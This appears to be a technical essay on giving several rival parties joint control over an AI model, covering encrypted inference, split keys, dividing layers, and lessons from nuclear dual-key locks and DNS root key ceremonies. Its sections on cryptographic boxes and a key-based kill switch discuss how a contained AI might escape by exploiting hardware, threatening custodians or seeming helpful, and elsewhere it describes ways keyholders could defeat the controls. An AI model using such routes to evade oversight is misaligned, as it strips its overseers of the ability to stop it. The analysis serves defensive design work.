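The small random numbers are noise, which grows with every multiplication. Here the remainders were 7 and 5 before the multiplication and 35 after it. If the machine multiplies by 409 again, the noise reaches 175. Because 175 is more than 101, the remainder is now 74, which is even, so the result wrongly decrypts to 0.

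Real schemes use much larger numbers and allow more multiplications, but still fewer than a language model needs. The machine therefore has to perform *bootstrapping* from time to time, which means running the decryption procedure on data that stays encrypted. This produces a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier studies found that bootstrapping takes up most of the running time. The machine also has to use polynomials to approximate functions other than sums and products.

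To share control, the parties encrypt the weights and split the decryption key. Martic and colleagues describe the result as retaining control over how the model is used. The parties control access to the model's output, not the ability to run it. Anyone with the encrypted weights can perform forward passes, but the answers stay unreadable until four keyholders help decrypt them. If two refuse, nobody can use the output.

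The keyholders would have to check what they were decrypting. The weights and the answers are encrypted with the same key, so Alpha could submit encrypted weights and claim they were an answer. It could also alter the program so that the model's replies revealed its weights. Before contributing its part of the key, each keyholder would need to repeat the computation or receive a proof that the approved program had produced the encrypted result.

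Nearly all the research on encrypted computation with language models aims to hide a user's question from the company running the model, rather than to hide the model itself. The user encrypts the question and holds the key, while the company keeps a complete, readable copy of the weights on its server. Encrypting the weights as well would slow every multiplication by a weight, so a model under shared control would run more slowly than the published speeds.

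### Cryptographic boxes and a kill switch made of keys

In 2010 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested using homomorphic encryption to contain a dangerous AI. In his *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the AI runs in encrypted form on a machine kept away from the private key. Its computation has no detectable effect on the outside world, because an observer who could tell the AI apart from a harmless program would have broken the encryption. A second encrypted program checks the AI's answer. The operator first decrypts a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and decrypts the answer only if it did.

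Christiano wanted to contain an AI, so his scheme doesn't divide the key among rivals. Commenters doubted that anyone could write an automatic test for whether an AI is friendly, and he agreed that this test, rather than the encryption, was the weak point. He thought the scheme could also be used for problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Keyholders could use a similar check to reject a ciphertext that contains raw weights, though the check might miss weights disguised as ordinary text.

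A later forum post, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, combines an encrypted AI with a split key. Developers would train and run the AI entirely under homomorphic encryption. Any *m* of *n* custodians could together send it readable data or read its output. They would do this by entering their key shares into an obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that it still works but hides the key it handles. The custodians would monitor the AI's inputs and outputs, and if it behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to leave fewer than *m*.

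If reconstructing the key requires four of five shares, destroying two makes the key unrecoverable. Unlike refusing a lease, destroying shares can't be undone, so it would be safer to withhold them first and destroy them only after an investigation.

The post lists several limitations of the system. Someone might break the obfuscation and steal *m* shares, or the AI might break the encryption, and nobody knows how intelligent it would have to be. Custodians would struggle to foresee what the AI's decrypted output might lead to, and to agree on which behaviour is malignant and recognise it. Someone also has to choose the custodians. Passing every question and answer through them and their filters would create a bottleneck, and requiring more keys would make the system safer but less usable. The system would also need so much computing power that the AI couldn't compete with an ordinary one.

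One commenter objected that a physical shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for *N* people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch was not the weak point. An AI could instead exploit a flaw in the hardware, threaten the custodians, or seem so helpful that people let it run the world. Another commenter pointed out that humans must see the decrypted output to notice that something is wrong, which makes them easier to attack than the encryption.

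The post's author conceded that humans are the weakest link and called the scheme a marginal improvement on a physical switch. The author added that stolen weights would be useless without the key, that custodians could stay anonymous and so be harder to threaten, and that splitting a cryptographic key would cause less of a bottleneck than gathering people with physical keys. The author also saw no reason not to use both the scheme and a physical switch.

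The point about stolen weights matters most for shared control, because encryption protects every copy of the file, whereas a switch works only in one server room. But this holds only if the model never existed in readable form, so the developers would have to accept the overhead of encryption throughout training too. Anonymity suits rival states and companies less well, because each would want to know who else can block the model.

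### What it costs in 2026

In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the overhead at more than 1,000 times per multiplication for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multi-party computation. They concluded that neither could train large neural networks. Researchers have since used both methods to run complete language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but not to train them.

For ordinary inference, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, measured 38 to 40 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B on one machine, or about 0.025 seconds per token. (Their own "multiparty" method divides unencrypted layers among servers and doesn't use secret shares.)

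*From Models to Services* (2026) credits the PUMA system with the first multi-party result for a model with 7 billion weights. Three semi-honest parties took about five minutes to generate one token, roughly 12,000 times as long as ordinary inference. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B using homomorphic encryption on a GPU, about 4,000 times as long as ordinary inference. Hardware and models differ between these studies, so the ratios are only rough. They are much higher than the 2018 multi-party figure because they cover the whole computation, including network delays and non-linear steps.

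Reading a prompt is faster per token than writing an answer, because the machine can process all the prompt's tokens together. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs.

| Source | Method | Model | Setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Multi-party, two parties | BERT-Base, 110 million weights | Fast local network | 5–6 seconds for 128 tokens |
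| Huang and colleagues | Multi-party, two parties | BERT-Base, 110 million weights | Slow long-distance network | 243–301 seconds for 128 tokens |
| *From Models to Services* | Multi-party, three parties (PUMA) | 7 billion weights | Semi-honest parties | About 300 seconds per generated token |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic, readable weights | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Under 100 seconds per generated token |
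| You and colleagues | Homomorphic, readable weights | Llama-3-8B | Eight GPUs | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens |

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 1,652 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100 chip, and that a new one is 4.51 times faster, taking about 366 seconds. *TurboFHE* took 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100. Eight chips were only about four times as fast as one. Huang and colleagues expect computing hardware to keep improving faster than long-distance networks, which would favour homomorphic encryption over the multi-party method.

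Frontier models are much further from being practical to run this way. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer from an 8-billion-weight model takes about 14 hours. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but if one had a trillion weights and the time grew in proportion, each token would take about three and a half hours and the whole answer more than two months. Some large models save work by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Encryption makes that saving hard to keep, because the choice of weights depends on data that nobody is allowed to see.

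The forum post *FHE can't save us* estimates that encrypted containment has an overhead of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and argues that it is unlikely to become practical in time. It also warns that if the method did succeed, it would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Splitting the key among rivals would reduce this danger, but a few keyholders would still be in charge.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues judge that secure enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. An enclave slows the model only slightly, which explains why a company would choose one despite having to trust the chip maker. The cryptographic methods might suit a much smaller model that the keyholders consult only occasionally for short answers. To answer a yes-or-no question, the machine has to read the prompt and produce a single token. At *TurboFHE*'s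 speed, this would take under half a minute if the weights didn't also have to be secret.

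## Dividing a model's layers between the parties

Model splitting avoids most of the overhead of encrypted computation by giving each party some of the model's layers unencrypted. Each party runs its own layers at full speed and passes the results on, so the model produces no output if any party refuses. Martic and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee than cryptography offers. A party that lacks some of the layers may be able to train replacements, so the protection depends on how expensive that training is.

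### One training step with two parties

In their example, Alice holds the model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. A training step goes as follows:

1. Alice runs the training data through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through the remaining layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards through his layers to calculate how each weight affected the error.
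4. He sends Alice the gradients, which show how changes in her activations would change the error.
5. Alice uses them to finish the calculation for her own layer.

Alice and Bob need only the forward half of this exchange to use the finished model. If Alice stops, Bob has no input to work on, and if Bob stops, Alice has activations but no answer.

Training this way also avoids the problem of the complete copy, because neither party ever holds the other's layers.

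### The model completion problem

Suppose Bob wants to run the model without Alice. Martic and colleagues assume the worst realistic case, in which he has all the training data and everything else except her weights. They call his task the model completion problem, and ask how much training he needs to recover the model's original performance.

They measure the answer as a fraction of the original training cost:

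MC-hardness(α) = inf over *T*′ of E[ *C*′(ℓ_α) / *C*(ℓ_α) ]

*C* is the number of steps that the original training took to reach an error level ℓ_α, and *C*′ is the number that a retraining method *T*′ takes to reach the same level from the partial model. E is the average over repeated runs, and "inf" means that the fastest available method is used. α is the fraction of the original improvement that Bob wants to recover. If training cut the error from 100% to 40%, then α = 1 means getting back to 40%, and α = 0.9 means getting to 46%. If the original training reached 46% after 10,000 steps and Bob reaches it in 2,000, the hardness at α = 0.9 is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2.

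The hardness can't exceed 1, because Bob can always train the whole model from scratch. Splitting therefore does little to restrain a party that can afford to train a frontier model alone. It suits parties that had to pool their resources to build the model.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Martic and colleagues trained five systems, replaced one part of each with random numbers, and retrained it. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA, are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. A3C's results are averages over 44 Atari games, and Rainbow's are averages over 54. A single IMPALA agent learned 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments.

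The main retraining method adjusts all the weights, and the alternative adjusts only the missing ones. The table shows how much training the faster method needed, as a share of the training originally needed to reach the same level. Each range goes from the easiest part to the hardest, using the median of repeated runs.

| System | Full performance | Half the original improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
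| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, without stored experience | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| Rainbow, with stored experience | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 28–62% |

Martic and colleagues report that full recovery takes about 40% of the original training in many settings. Partial recovery often takes much less. ResNet50 regained 90% of its original improvement with 2–15% of the training, which might be enough for a keyholder that wants a useful model rather than an identical one.

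The number of missing weights made little difference to how hard they were to replace. In A3C, the first layer has under 1% of the weights but took 66% to replace, while a later layer with 93% of the weights took 33%. Early layers may be harder to replace because all later layers depend on their output. An AlexNet with 55 million weights was no harder to complete than one with 7 million, so the parties can't judge the security of a split by how many weights each party holds.

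Martic and colleagues conclude that reinforcement-learning agents are harder to complete than image classifiers. An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it has to explore the game again to gather useful experience. The Rainbow agent was much easier to complete when the attacker had a store of the trained agent's past moves and their results. However, three of the six parts of the A3C agent were easier to replace than any part of the image classifier ResNet50.

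### Why these figures are upper bounds

The true hardness depends on the fastest method anyone could find, and Martic and colleagues tried only a few. Besides the two main methods, they tried giving A3C larger replacement layers, which did worse, and different random starting weights, which made no clear difference. Every figure in the table is therefore an upper bound on the hardness, and they warn that much faster methods probably exist.

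Some of the retraining figures may reflect the chosen training schedule more than the difficulty of replacing a layer. Researchers usually reduce the size of the weight adjustments at set points during training, and performance often jumps soon afterwards. With AlexNet, Martic and colleagues made the first reduction after 60,000 batches in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. Recovering 90% of the improvement took exactly 50% as much training as the original, whichever layer was missing. ResNet50 regained full performance with about 35% as much training as the original, just after a reduction scheduled a third of the way through. An earlier reduction might have lowered some of these figures.

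### Missing layers in a language model

The 2018 percentages do not apply to today's language models. AlexNet had about 26 million weights, while language models have billions and use a different structure, the transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so when a layer is missing, the next one still receives much of its usual input. ResNet50 also has shortcuts around its layers, which may be why partial recovery was so easy.

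More recent evidence comes from pruning, which means removing layers to make a model smaller. In *No Free Swap* (2026), researchers removed one or three of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned it for 200 short steps on about 26,000 tokens of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning undid 60% of the damage from losing one layer and 48% of the damage from losing three. The intact model had a perplexity of 17.3 after the same fine-tuning, and the pruned models ended 0.3 and 1.7 points higher. But perplexity on encyclopedia text is a narrow test, and pruners choose layers the model can spare, while keyholders would want to withhold the ones it needs most.

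Some layers matter much more than others to a model's performance. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing each of the 30 layers of a model with 135 million weights. Ten layers were redundant, and removing one of them slightly improved the model. Removing the most important layer made its perplexity more than 600 times worse. That makes it a good layer to withhold, though a layer whose removal does great damage may not be hard to replace.

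A larger missing piece may also be replaceable. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied training runs that permanently lose a group of consecutive layers when computers fail. They filled each gap with a weighted average of the groups on either side, which worked much better in an early comparison than the random weights Martic and colleagues had used. A model with 1.5 billion weights, divided into six groups of four layers, reached a perplexity of 17.6 despite frequently losing layers, compared with 16.1 when it lost none. The method can't replace two neighbouring groups at once, and replacing the first or last group requires a different training procedure from the start. The model could also recover during the rest of its training, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to replace layers missing from a finished model.

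An attacker inside the group has a further advantage, which Martic and colleagues mention but did not test. Whenever the shared model runs, the keyholder before the missing part sends it activations, and the keyholder after it receives the results. If both keep records, they have matching inputs and outputs for the part they want to replace. Two pruning methods show how to use such records. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) replaces removed layers with a single linear calculation fitted to the original model's activations, without further training. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) fits a similar repair using 128 text sequences, which a busy model might process in seconds.

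According to *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), activations can also reveal most of a user's text, so the keyholders may be able to read one another's questions.

### Copying the model from its answers

A keyholder can also imitate the model without replacing any layers, by training a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) warns that copying a model's capabilities can take only a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars. The student is usually smaller and only approximates the teacher, but altering the teacher's answers is generally not enough to prevent distillation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of parameters remains impractical.

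Distillation threatens every form of shared control that lets a keyholder see the answers, including enclaves and encrypted computation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence should be judged against a stated number of queries and of distinct prompts. Splitting the model makes a usage limit easier to enforce, because every forward pass goes through every keyholder's layers. Each keyholder can count the passes itself and stop at an agreed number. A limit low enough to prevent copying might also rule out much ordinary use.

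### Splitting a model so that any four of five can run it

If each of the five keyholders holds a different fifth of the model, all five must take part to run it, so any one of them can stop it. To let any four run it, the parties can instead divide the layers into ten parts and give copies of each part to a different pair of keyholders, as with the keys to the padlocks on Shamir's cabinet. Any four keyholders then have all ten parts, but any three lack the part that only the other two hold.

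This makes it easier for a coalition to complete the model. The table shows how much of the model a coalition already holds if the parts are equal in size.

| Keyholders in the coalition | Five parts, all five must take part | Ten parts, any four can run the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |

Under the four-of-five rule, Alpha, Beta and Alpha's government would need to rebuild only a tenth of the model. For a model with 36 layers, that is three or four layers, about as many as *No Free Swap* removed. Each of the ten parts is missing from some group of three parties, so all ten must be hard to replace. The small model in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* has only eight critical layers, too few to put one in each part.

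Dividing every layer between the keyholders would probably be no safer. Martic and colleagues expect a model that lacks only some of the weights in each layer to be easy to complete, because dropout, a common technique, already trains networks to work with some of their units missing.

### Making stolen parts go out of date

Even if the keyholders don't collude, a thief could steal their parts one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts regularly so that parts stolen at different times don't work together. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 4 and the next multiplies by 3, so together they multiply by 12. If the parties double the first number and halve the second, they get 8 and 1.5, which still multiply to 12. A thief who stole the 4 before the change and the 1.5 after it would get 6 instead of 12. The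 real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers.

In tests on a single machine, making such a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. To simulate an attack, Long and colleagues combined layers of Llama 3.2 1B from different times. The combined model performed about as badly as an untrained one, and retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Like the 2018 figures, this result holds only until someone finds a faster attack.

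The protection is much weaker against the keyholders. Three colluding keyholders can combine their parts from the same moment, which fit together. Neighbours also have to share each random matrix to make the change, and the method relies on them to delete it afterwards. Permanent keyholders could keep the matrices and use them to update an old stolen part.

### Delay between distant sites

Splitting adds little computation but a lot of waiting, because for each token the activations have to pass through every keyholder's layers in turn. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, give a simple formula for the time to produce an answer:

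time = *L* × *n* × (*c* + *BD*/*S* + *r*)

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *n* the number of sites, *c* the computing time at each site and *r* the fixed network delay per transfer. The middle term is the time to send the data, where *B* is the number of requests processed together, *D* the amount of data per token and *S* the connection speed.

Chen and colleagues divided LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion weights, among three computers. When all three were in one data centre, sending activations between them took 10 milliseconds, or 18% of the running time. When they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 58 milliseconds, or 57% of the running time.

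Answers would take longer if the keyholders were on different continents. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sending one token's activations between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. With five keyholders and five such transfers per token, the transfers would add five minutes to a 500-token answer. That is a long wait in a conversation but far less than the 14 hours for an encrypted model with only 8 billion weights. Long and colleagues cite speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight model on Petals, which splits models among computers across the internet.

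Speculative decoding can reduce the number of trips. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), a model split between two machines became too slow for interactive use without speculative decoding once the delay exceeded about 25 milliseconds per hop. With it and other improvements, the model stayed usable at 100 milliseconds. But the drafts add to the data sent. When Chen and colleagues processed 32 requests together, speculative decoding helped on a very fast network, but their system switched it off at 500 megabits per second and below. By their formulas, it can help a single conversation at much lower bandwidth.

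No technique removes the time data takes to travel between the parties. For a related way of dividing the work, *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) finds that extra bandwidth can't achieve a 40-millisecond response when the sites are farther apart than the width of a metropolitan area. Keyholders who want fast answers therefore have a reason to keep their parts of the model close together, even if separating them would be safer.

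### Why federated learning gives nobody a right to stop

Federated learning divides the data instead of the model. Each participant receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages these changes and distributes the updated model. Hospitals could use this to train a model together without sharing patients' records.

If Beta leaves such a project, it can withhold its data from future training, but the others can continue training without it and can still use the model they have already trained, because they each have a complete copy. Federated learning meets neither the run condition nor the halt condition, because any participant can run its copy alone and none can halt the rest.

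A party that holds part of a split model can veto its use only if the others cannot replace that part, either from a spare copy or by retraining. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes models that many contributors would train and run together, but that no group could extract for less than the cost of training from scratch. Long and colleagues design a system for such models and keep several copies of every part, so that the model survives when participants leave. They warn that nobody could inspect or disable the model's weights, which might help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

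## Which components must be physically separated, and where to keep them

Critch and Krueger suggest physically separating a system's components because cryptography alone may not satisfy stakeholders who worry about cybersecurity. A remote attacker could exploit a flaw in the execution gate's code to start the model, but stealing a smartcard from a safe requires physical access.

Separation helps only if different parties control the sites. If Alpha keeps the weights in one city and the key in another, but its own staff run both sites, its management can order the two brought together. Separation also works better for objects than for files, because a party can hand over a file and still keep a copy. The keyholders can control chips, buildings and power lines by deciding who holds them, but the weights also need to be encrypted wherever they are.

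### What each component lets its holder do

| Component | What a party holding it could do alone | Whom to keep it from |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Run the model, given enough chips | Everyone, by keeping them inside sealed hardware |
| Encrypted weights and backups | Nothing without the key, though destroying every copy would end the model | Anyone who holds a recovery key or four key shares |
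| One key share | Refuse to contribute it | The other keyholders |
| Execution gate | Run the model without approval, if the party can alter the gate | Whoever runs the machines |
| Computing hardware | Switch the model off, or run any readable copy | Anyone with readable weights, or with a backup and its key |
| Firmware-signing keys | Authorise software that skips the gate's checks | Whoever runs the machines, and that party's government |
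| Clock that ends a lease | Turn it back to extend a lease, or forward to end one early | Whoever runs the machines |
| Power and network | Stop the model | Whoever runs the machines, because they could reconnect it |
| Recovery keys | Decrypt any backup it can obtain, without the keyholders | Any single party |

Most of these components are dangerous only in combination. A government with a backup, a recovery key and a large computing centre has everything it needs to run the system, even if a different department holds each one. The keyholders therefore have to check what each coalition could do by combining all its components.

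### Finding every route to a running model

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, describe a method for this. An analyst picks one action, such as running the model, and lists every route by which it could happen, including software updates, repairs and key recovery. For each route *w*, the analyst writes down the set of parties whose cooperation it needs, Req(*w*). A coalition *X* can cause the action if

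Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one route *w*

To act, a coalition must include everyone needed for at least one route. The analyst then discards every coalition that contains a smaller one able to act, leaving only those that need all their members. Parties under common control count as one.

In one example, a device signs documents on commands from one party, subject to a check run by a second. A third party can install maintenance firmware and produce signatures without either of them. The smallest coalitions that can produce a signature are therefore the first two parties together and the third party alone. When Wu and colleagues analysed their own company's protocol, they found that the ordinary route needed five parties, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three.

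They also give four tests of whether a check is independent of a party. The check fails if the party can change the check's rules, supply everything the check needs to accept a request, disable the check without blocking the action, or bypass it. A software gate on Alpha's servers fails the first test because Alpha can edit it.

The paper is a security company's preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its method can't find routes the analyst has overlooked, so a forgotten maintenance port would make a coalition look weaker than it is. The method can therefore show that a placement is unsafe but can't prove that one is safe.

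### A placement for the five keyholders

Suppose the keyholders choose a data centre in a third country and let the inspectorate run it.

| Component | Where it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, gate and clock | Sealed enclosures in the data centre | The inspectorate runs the machines, but opening an enclosure erases its keys |
| Encrypted weights | The data centre, with backups at Alpha and Beta | The inspectorate, Alpha and Beta each hold a copy |
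| Key shares | Each keyholder's own premises, with a spare at a second site | Each keyholder controls its own |
| Firmware-signing keys | With the chip maker and the keyholders | The maker and four keyholders must sign together |
| Power breaker | A room with two locks in the data centre | Each government can open one lock, and any two keyholders can cut the power by signed order |
| Network connection | The data centre | The inspectorate |
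| Recovery keys | None exist | Each keyholder relies on its own spare share |

Five keyholders can form 31 coalitions, counting each one alone.

| Coalition | Number of such coalitions | Can run the model | Can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Beta or either government alone | 4 | No | No |
| The inspectorate alone | 1 | No | Yes, by switching off the machines |
| Any two or three keyholders | 20 | No | Yes |
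| Both institutes and both governments | 1 | No, because they lack the machines | Yes |
| The inspectorate and three others | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All five | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The placement meets both the run condition and the halt condition, provided that the enclosures work, the chip maker doesn't help anyone cheat, nobody kept an earlier readable copy, and the host state doesn't interfere with the site.

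Because the inspectorate runs the building, it can stop the model by itself, and the other four can't run the model without it. Its vote alone gives it neither power. The rule has in effect changed from "any four" to "any four, including the inspectorate". The keyholders may want that, since it makes the inspectorate's vote matter when the institutes and governments all want to run the model. If they don't, they could open a second data centre under Beta's control, but they would then have two sites to protect.

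Alpha would be a worse choice to run the building, because it would have the same two powers, daily access to the enclosures, and the expertise to attack them. The inspectorate has that access too, so someone from another keyholder should be present whenever its staff work on the machines. Every keyholder should also receive its own copy of the gate's signed log. Wu and colleagues treat control over an action and control over its official record as separate powers, and a party with both could run the model and conceal the run.

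### A backup in the wrong vault

A different placement could look just as balanced. Suppose the keyholders use Alpha's existing data centre, in Alpha's country, and still require approval from any four of them. They worry that losing two key shares would destroy the model, so they put an encrypted backup and a recovery key in sealed bags in a vault belonging to Alpha's government. That government also has a national laboratory with enough chips to run the model.

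The ordinary route now needs Alpha, which runs the building, and any three others. The recovery route needs only Alpha's government, which can open the bags, decrypt the backup and run it at the laboratory. After discarding the larger sets, two coalitions remain:

- Alpha's government alone;
- Alpha, Beta, Beta's government and the inspectorate.

The four-of-five rule no longer restricts Alpha's government, because the other four can refuse every lease and even demolish Alpha's data centre without stopping the copy at the laboratory.

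Moving the vault to Beta's country would only give Beta's government the same power, if it had enough chips. Dividing the recovery key among three ministries of Alpha's government would not help, because they all answer to that government. Taking away the laboratory's chips might not help for long, since a government can requisition others. The best repair is to remove the recovery key from the vault, and either do without one or split it so that recovery also requires four of the five keyholders. It would then be safe to leave the encrypted backup with Alpha's government.

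### Dual keys and coded locks on nuclear weapons

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that neither country was supposed to launch alone. Twenty Royal Air Force squadrons operated 60 of the missiles while American personnel maintained the warheads, according to a short history published by Kirtland Air Force Base in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists reports that at one of the British bases, an American detachment kept custody of the warheads and handled any order to release them. Time magazine described newspaper pictures of an American major with keys around his neck and of the missile switch they fitted, which was marked "War and Peace".

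Britain and the United States both had to agree to a launch, so either could prevent one. But the missiles and warheads were kept on the same British bases, and American control there depended on a small detachment that British forces could have overpowered. An inspector holding a key in Alpha's data centre would be similarly vulnerable to Alpha.

The United States developed permissive action links partly for weapons stationed with allies. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. An allied base can then hold the weapon while the code stays elsewhere, just as Alpha can store encrypted weights while other parties hold key shares. Someone could bypass early locks by wiring around them, so engineers buried later versions deep inside the weapon. They also designed the weapon to disable itself if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried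 to tamper with it, so that it had to go back to the factory.

A short code is enough for a lock that disables itself after a few wrong tries, since a twelve-digit code has 10^12 possibilities. An encrypted file needs a far longer key, because a thief can copy the file and try keys on a computer without limit. At a billion tries a second, testing every twelve-digit code would take about 17 minutes.

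Even a good lock doesn't protect anything if too many people know the code. According to a well-known story, the code at American missile silos was once eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses permissive action links with "use control systems", a different kind of safeguard.

Minuteman missile crews also follow a two-person rule. They check a launch order against a code in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The two locks on the breaker room work the same way, but the guards answer to rival governments instead of one commander.

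The biggest difference between warheads and model weights is that weights can be copied. If Britain had taken an American warhead, the Americans would have found it missing, and Britain would have had only one. A party that copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can turn one copy into thousands. Dual custody therefore suits the chips and the power supply much better than the weights.

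### Guarding the internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates website names into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Its top-level key, the root key-signing key, lets computers detect forged answers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for this key. The key is kept in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it.

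CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) says the signing devices are kept in locked safes inside locked rooms. Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010) describes an early draft of the access procedures. The staff member administering the ceremony could pass the first three security tiers alone, but needed a witness for the next two. Other staff held the combinations to two safes, one containing the signing devices and the other containing the deposit boxes of outside "crypto officers".

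A signing ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff open the safes.
2. At least three of the seven crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes and take out their smartcards. None of the officers may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root zone.
3. They insert the cards into the signing device one at a time. The PIN for every card is 11223344, which IANA publishes, so security depends on who holds the cards.
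4. The device signs, and at least three officers stay in the room for as long as it is active.

Each quarterly ceremony produces overlapping signatures for about nine ten-day periods, and IANA limits each signature's validity to 21 days. The ceremony therefore works like approving nine leases in advance. Advance approval would save the five keyholders work, but a keyholder that changed its mind couldn't withdraw a lease it had already signed. Someone would have to hold back the later leases, which would give that party its own veto.

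Three of seven officers are enough to sign, so blocking a ceremony takes five refusals. That threshold favours keeping the system running, which makes sense when expired signatures could disrupt the internet. Recovering from lost equipment is harder because the backups are encrypted with another key, and restoring that key takes any five of its seven shares. The people holding the shares also come from outside organisations, and must prove every year that they still have them. If a courier loses track of a backup during delivery, IANA treats the key on it as compromised and never puts that key into service.

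The outside officers have less control than they appear to, because IANA requires every part needed to activate the signing devices, including the smartcards, to stay in the facility. The officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if too few officers can attend before the signatures expire, staff notify the officers, film the event and, if they have no other access to the cards, drill open the boxes. If staff can't reach either facility, they create a temporary key elsewhere.

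By Wu and colleagues' method, the operator alone is the smallest coalition that can sign. Filming makes an override visible but doesn't prevent it. This arrangement is reasonable for a service that must not fail, but keyholders who want a real veto over a model should take their smartcards home and forbid drilling.

A stolen root key is also easier to deal with than a stolen model. The operator can publish a new key, and computers that adopt it no longer need to trust the old one, but a thief can use a stolen model whether or not anybody trusts it.

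Tamper evidence protects some components better than others. IANA's staff keep backups in signed, sealed bags with serial numbers, so that a broken seal reveals interference. Such bags would suit smartcards and key shares, because the keyholders can replace a stolen share if they discover the theft before a thief has four. Readable weights need a self-erasing enclosure instead, because a copy could be running elsewhere by the time an inspector found a broken seal.

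### Seizure by the host state

Suppose the host state's soldiers take over the data centre during a week-long lease. They gain the chips, the encrypted weights and the running machines, whose enclosures contain readable weights. They have no key shares, so they can't renew the lease. Until the lease ends, they may be able to send the model requests or try to break into an enclosure without triggering the erasure.

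Anyone who seized a site at a random moment could keep running the model for an average of three and a half days with weekly leases, or 12 hours with daily ones. Shorter leases reduce this danger, but they need more frequent approvals and make it easier for a network failure to stop the model. The parties could also split the model's layers between sites in two countries, so that seizing one site would capture only part of the weights, but this would slow the model down.

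If the site were in Alpha's country, Alpha's government would start with its own share and could probably compel Alpha to surrender another. It would still need two more, but it would hold the machines while it looked for them. The main argument for choosing a third country is that its government would start with no shares. But a state outside the agreement could then stop the model at any time by closing the site. The host may also be an ally of one of the governments, so the keyholders have to consider whom it would help in a crisis.

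### Stopping the model through its power or network

Refusing a lease stops the model only if the gate works correctly, and a faulty gate may be the reason for wanting to stop the model. The breaker in the locked room is a second way to stop it. The breaker could be a simple device, separate from the servers, that holds the circuit closed only while it receives fresh signed messages from at least four keyholders. If two keyholders stop sending them, the breaker opens without waiting for the lease to end. It must be between the backup batteries and the chips, or the batteries would keep the model running.

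Someone who controls the site could bypass the breaker with a cable. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) describes how people might do this at home, connecting jump leads across their electricity meters after an attacker has cut off their power. But the keyholders only need to keep the power off briefly, because the chips' working memory normally loses its contents, including the key, soon after the power fails. The enclave then needs four key shares to start again, even if someone has restored the power.

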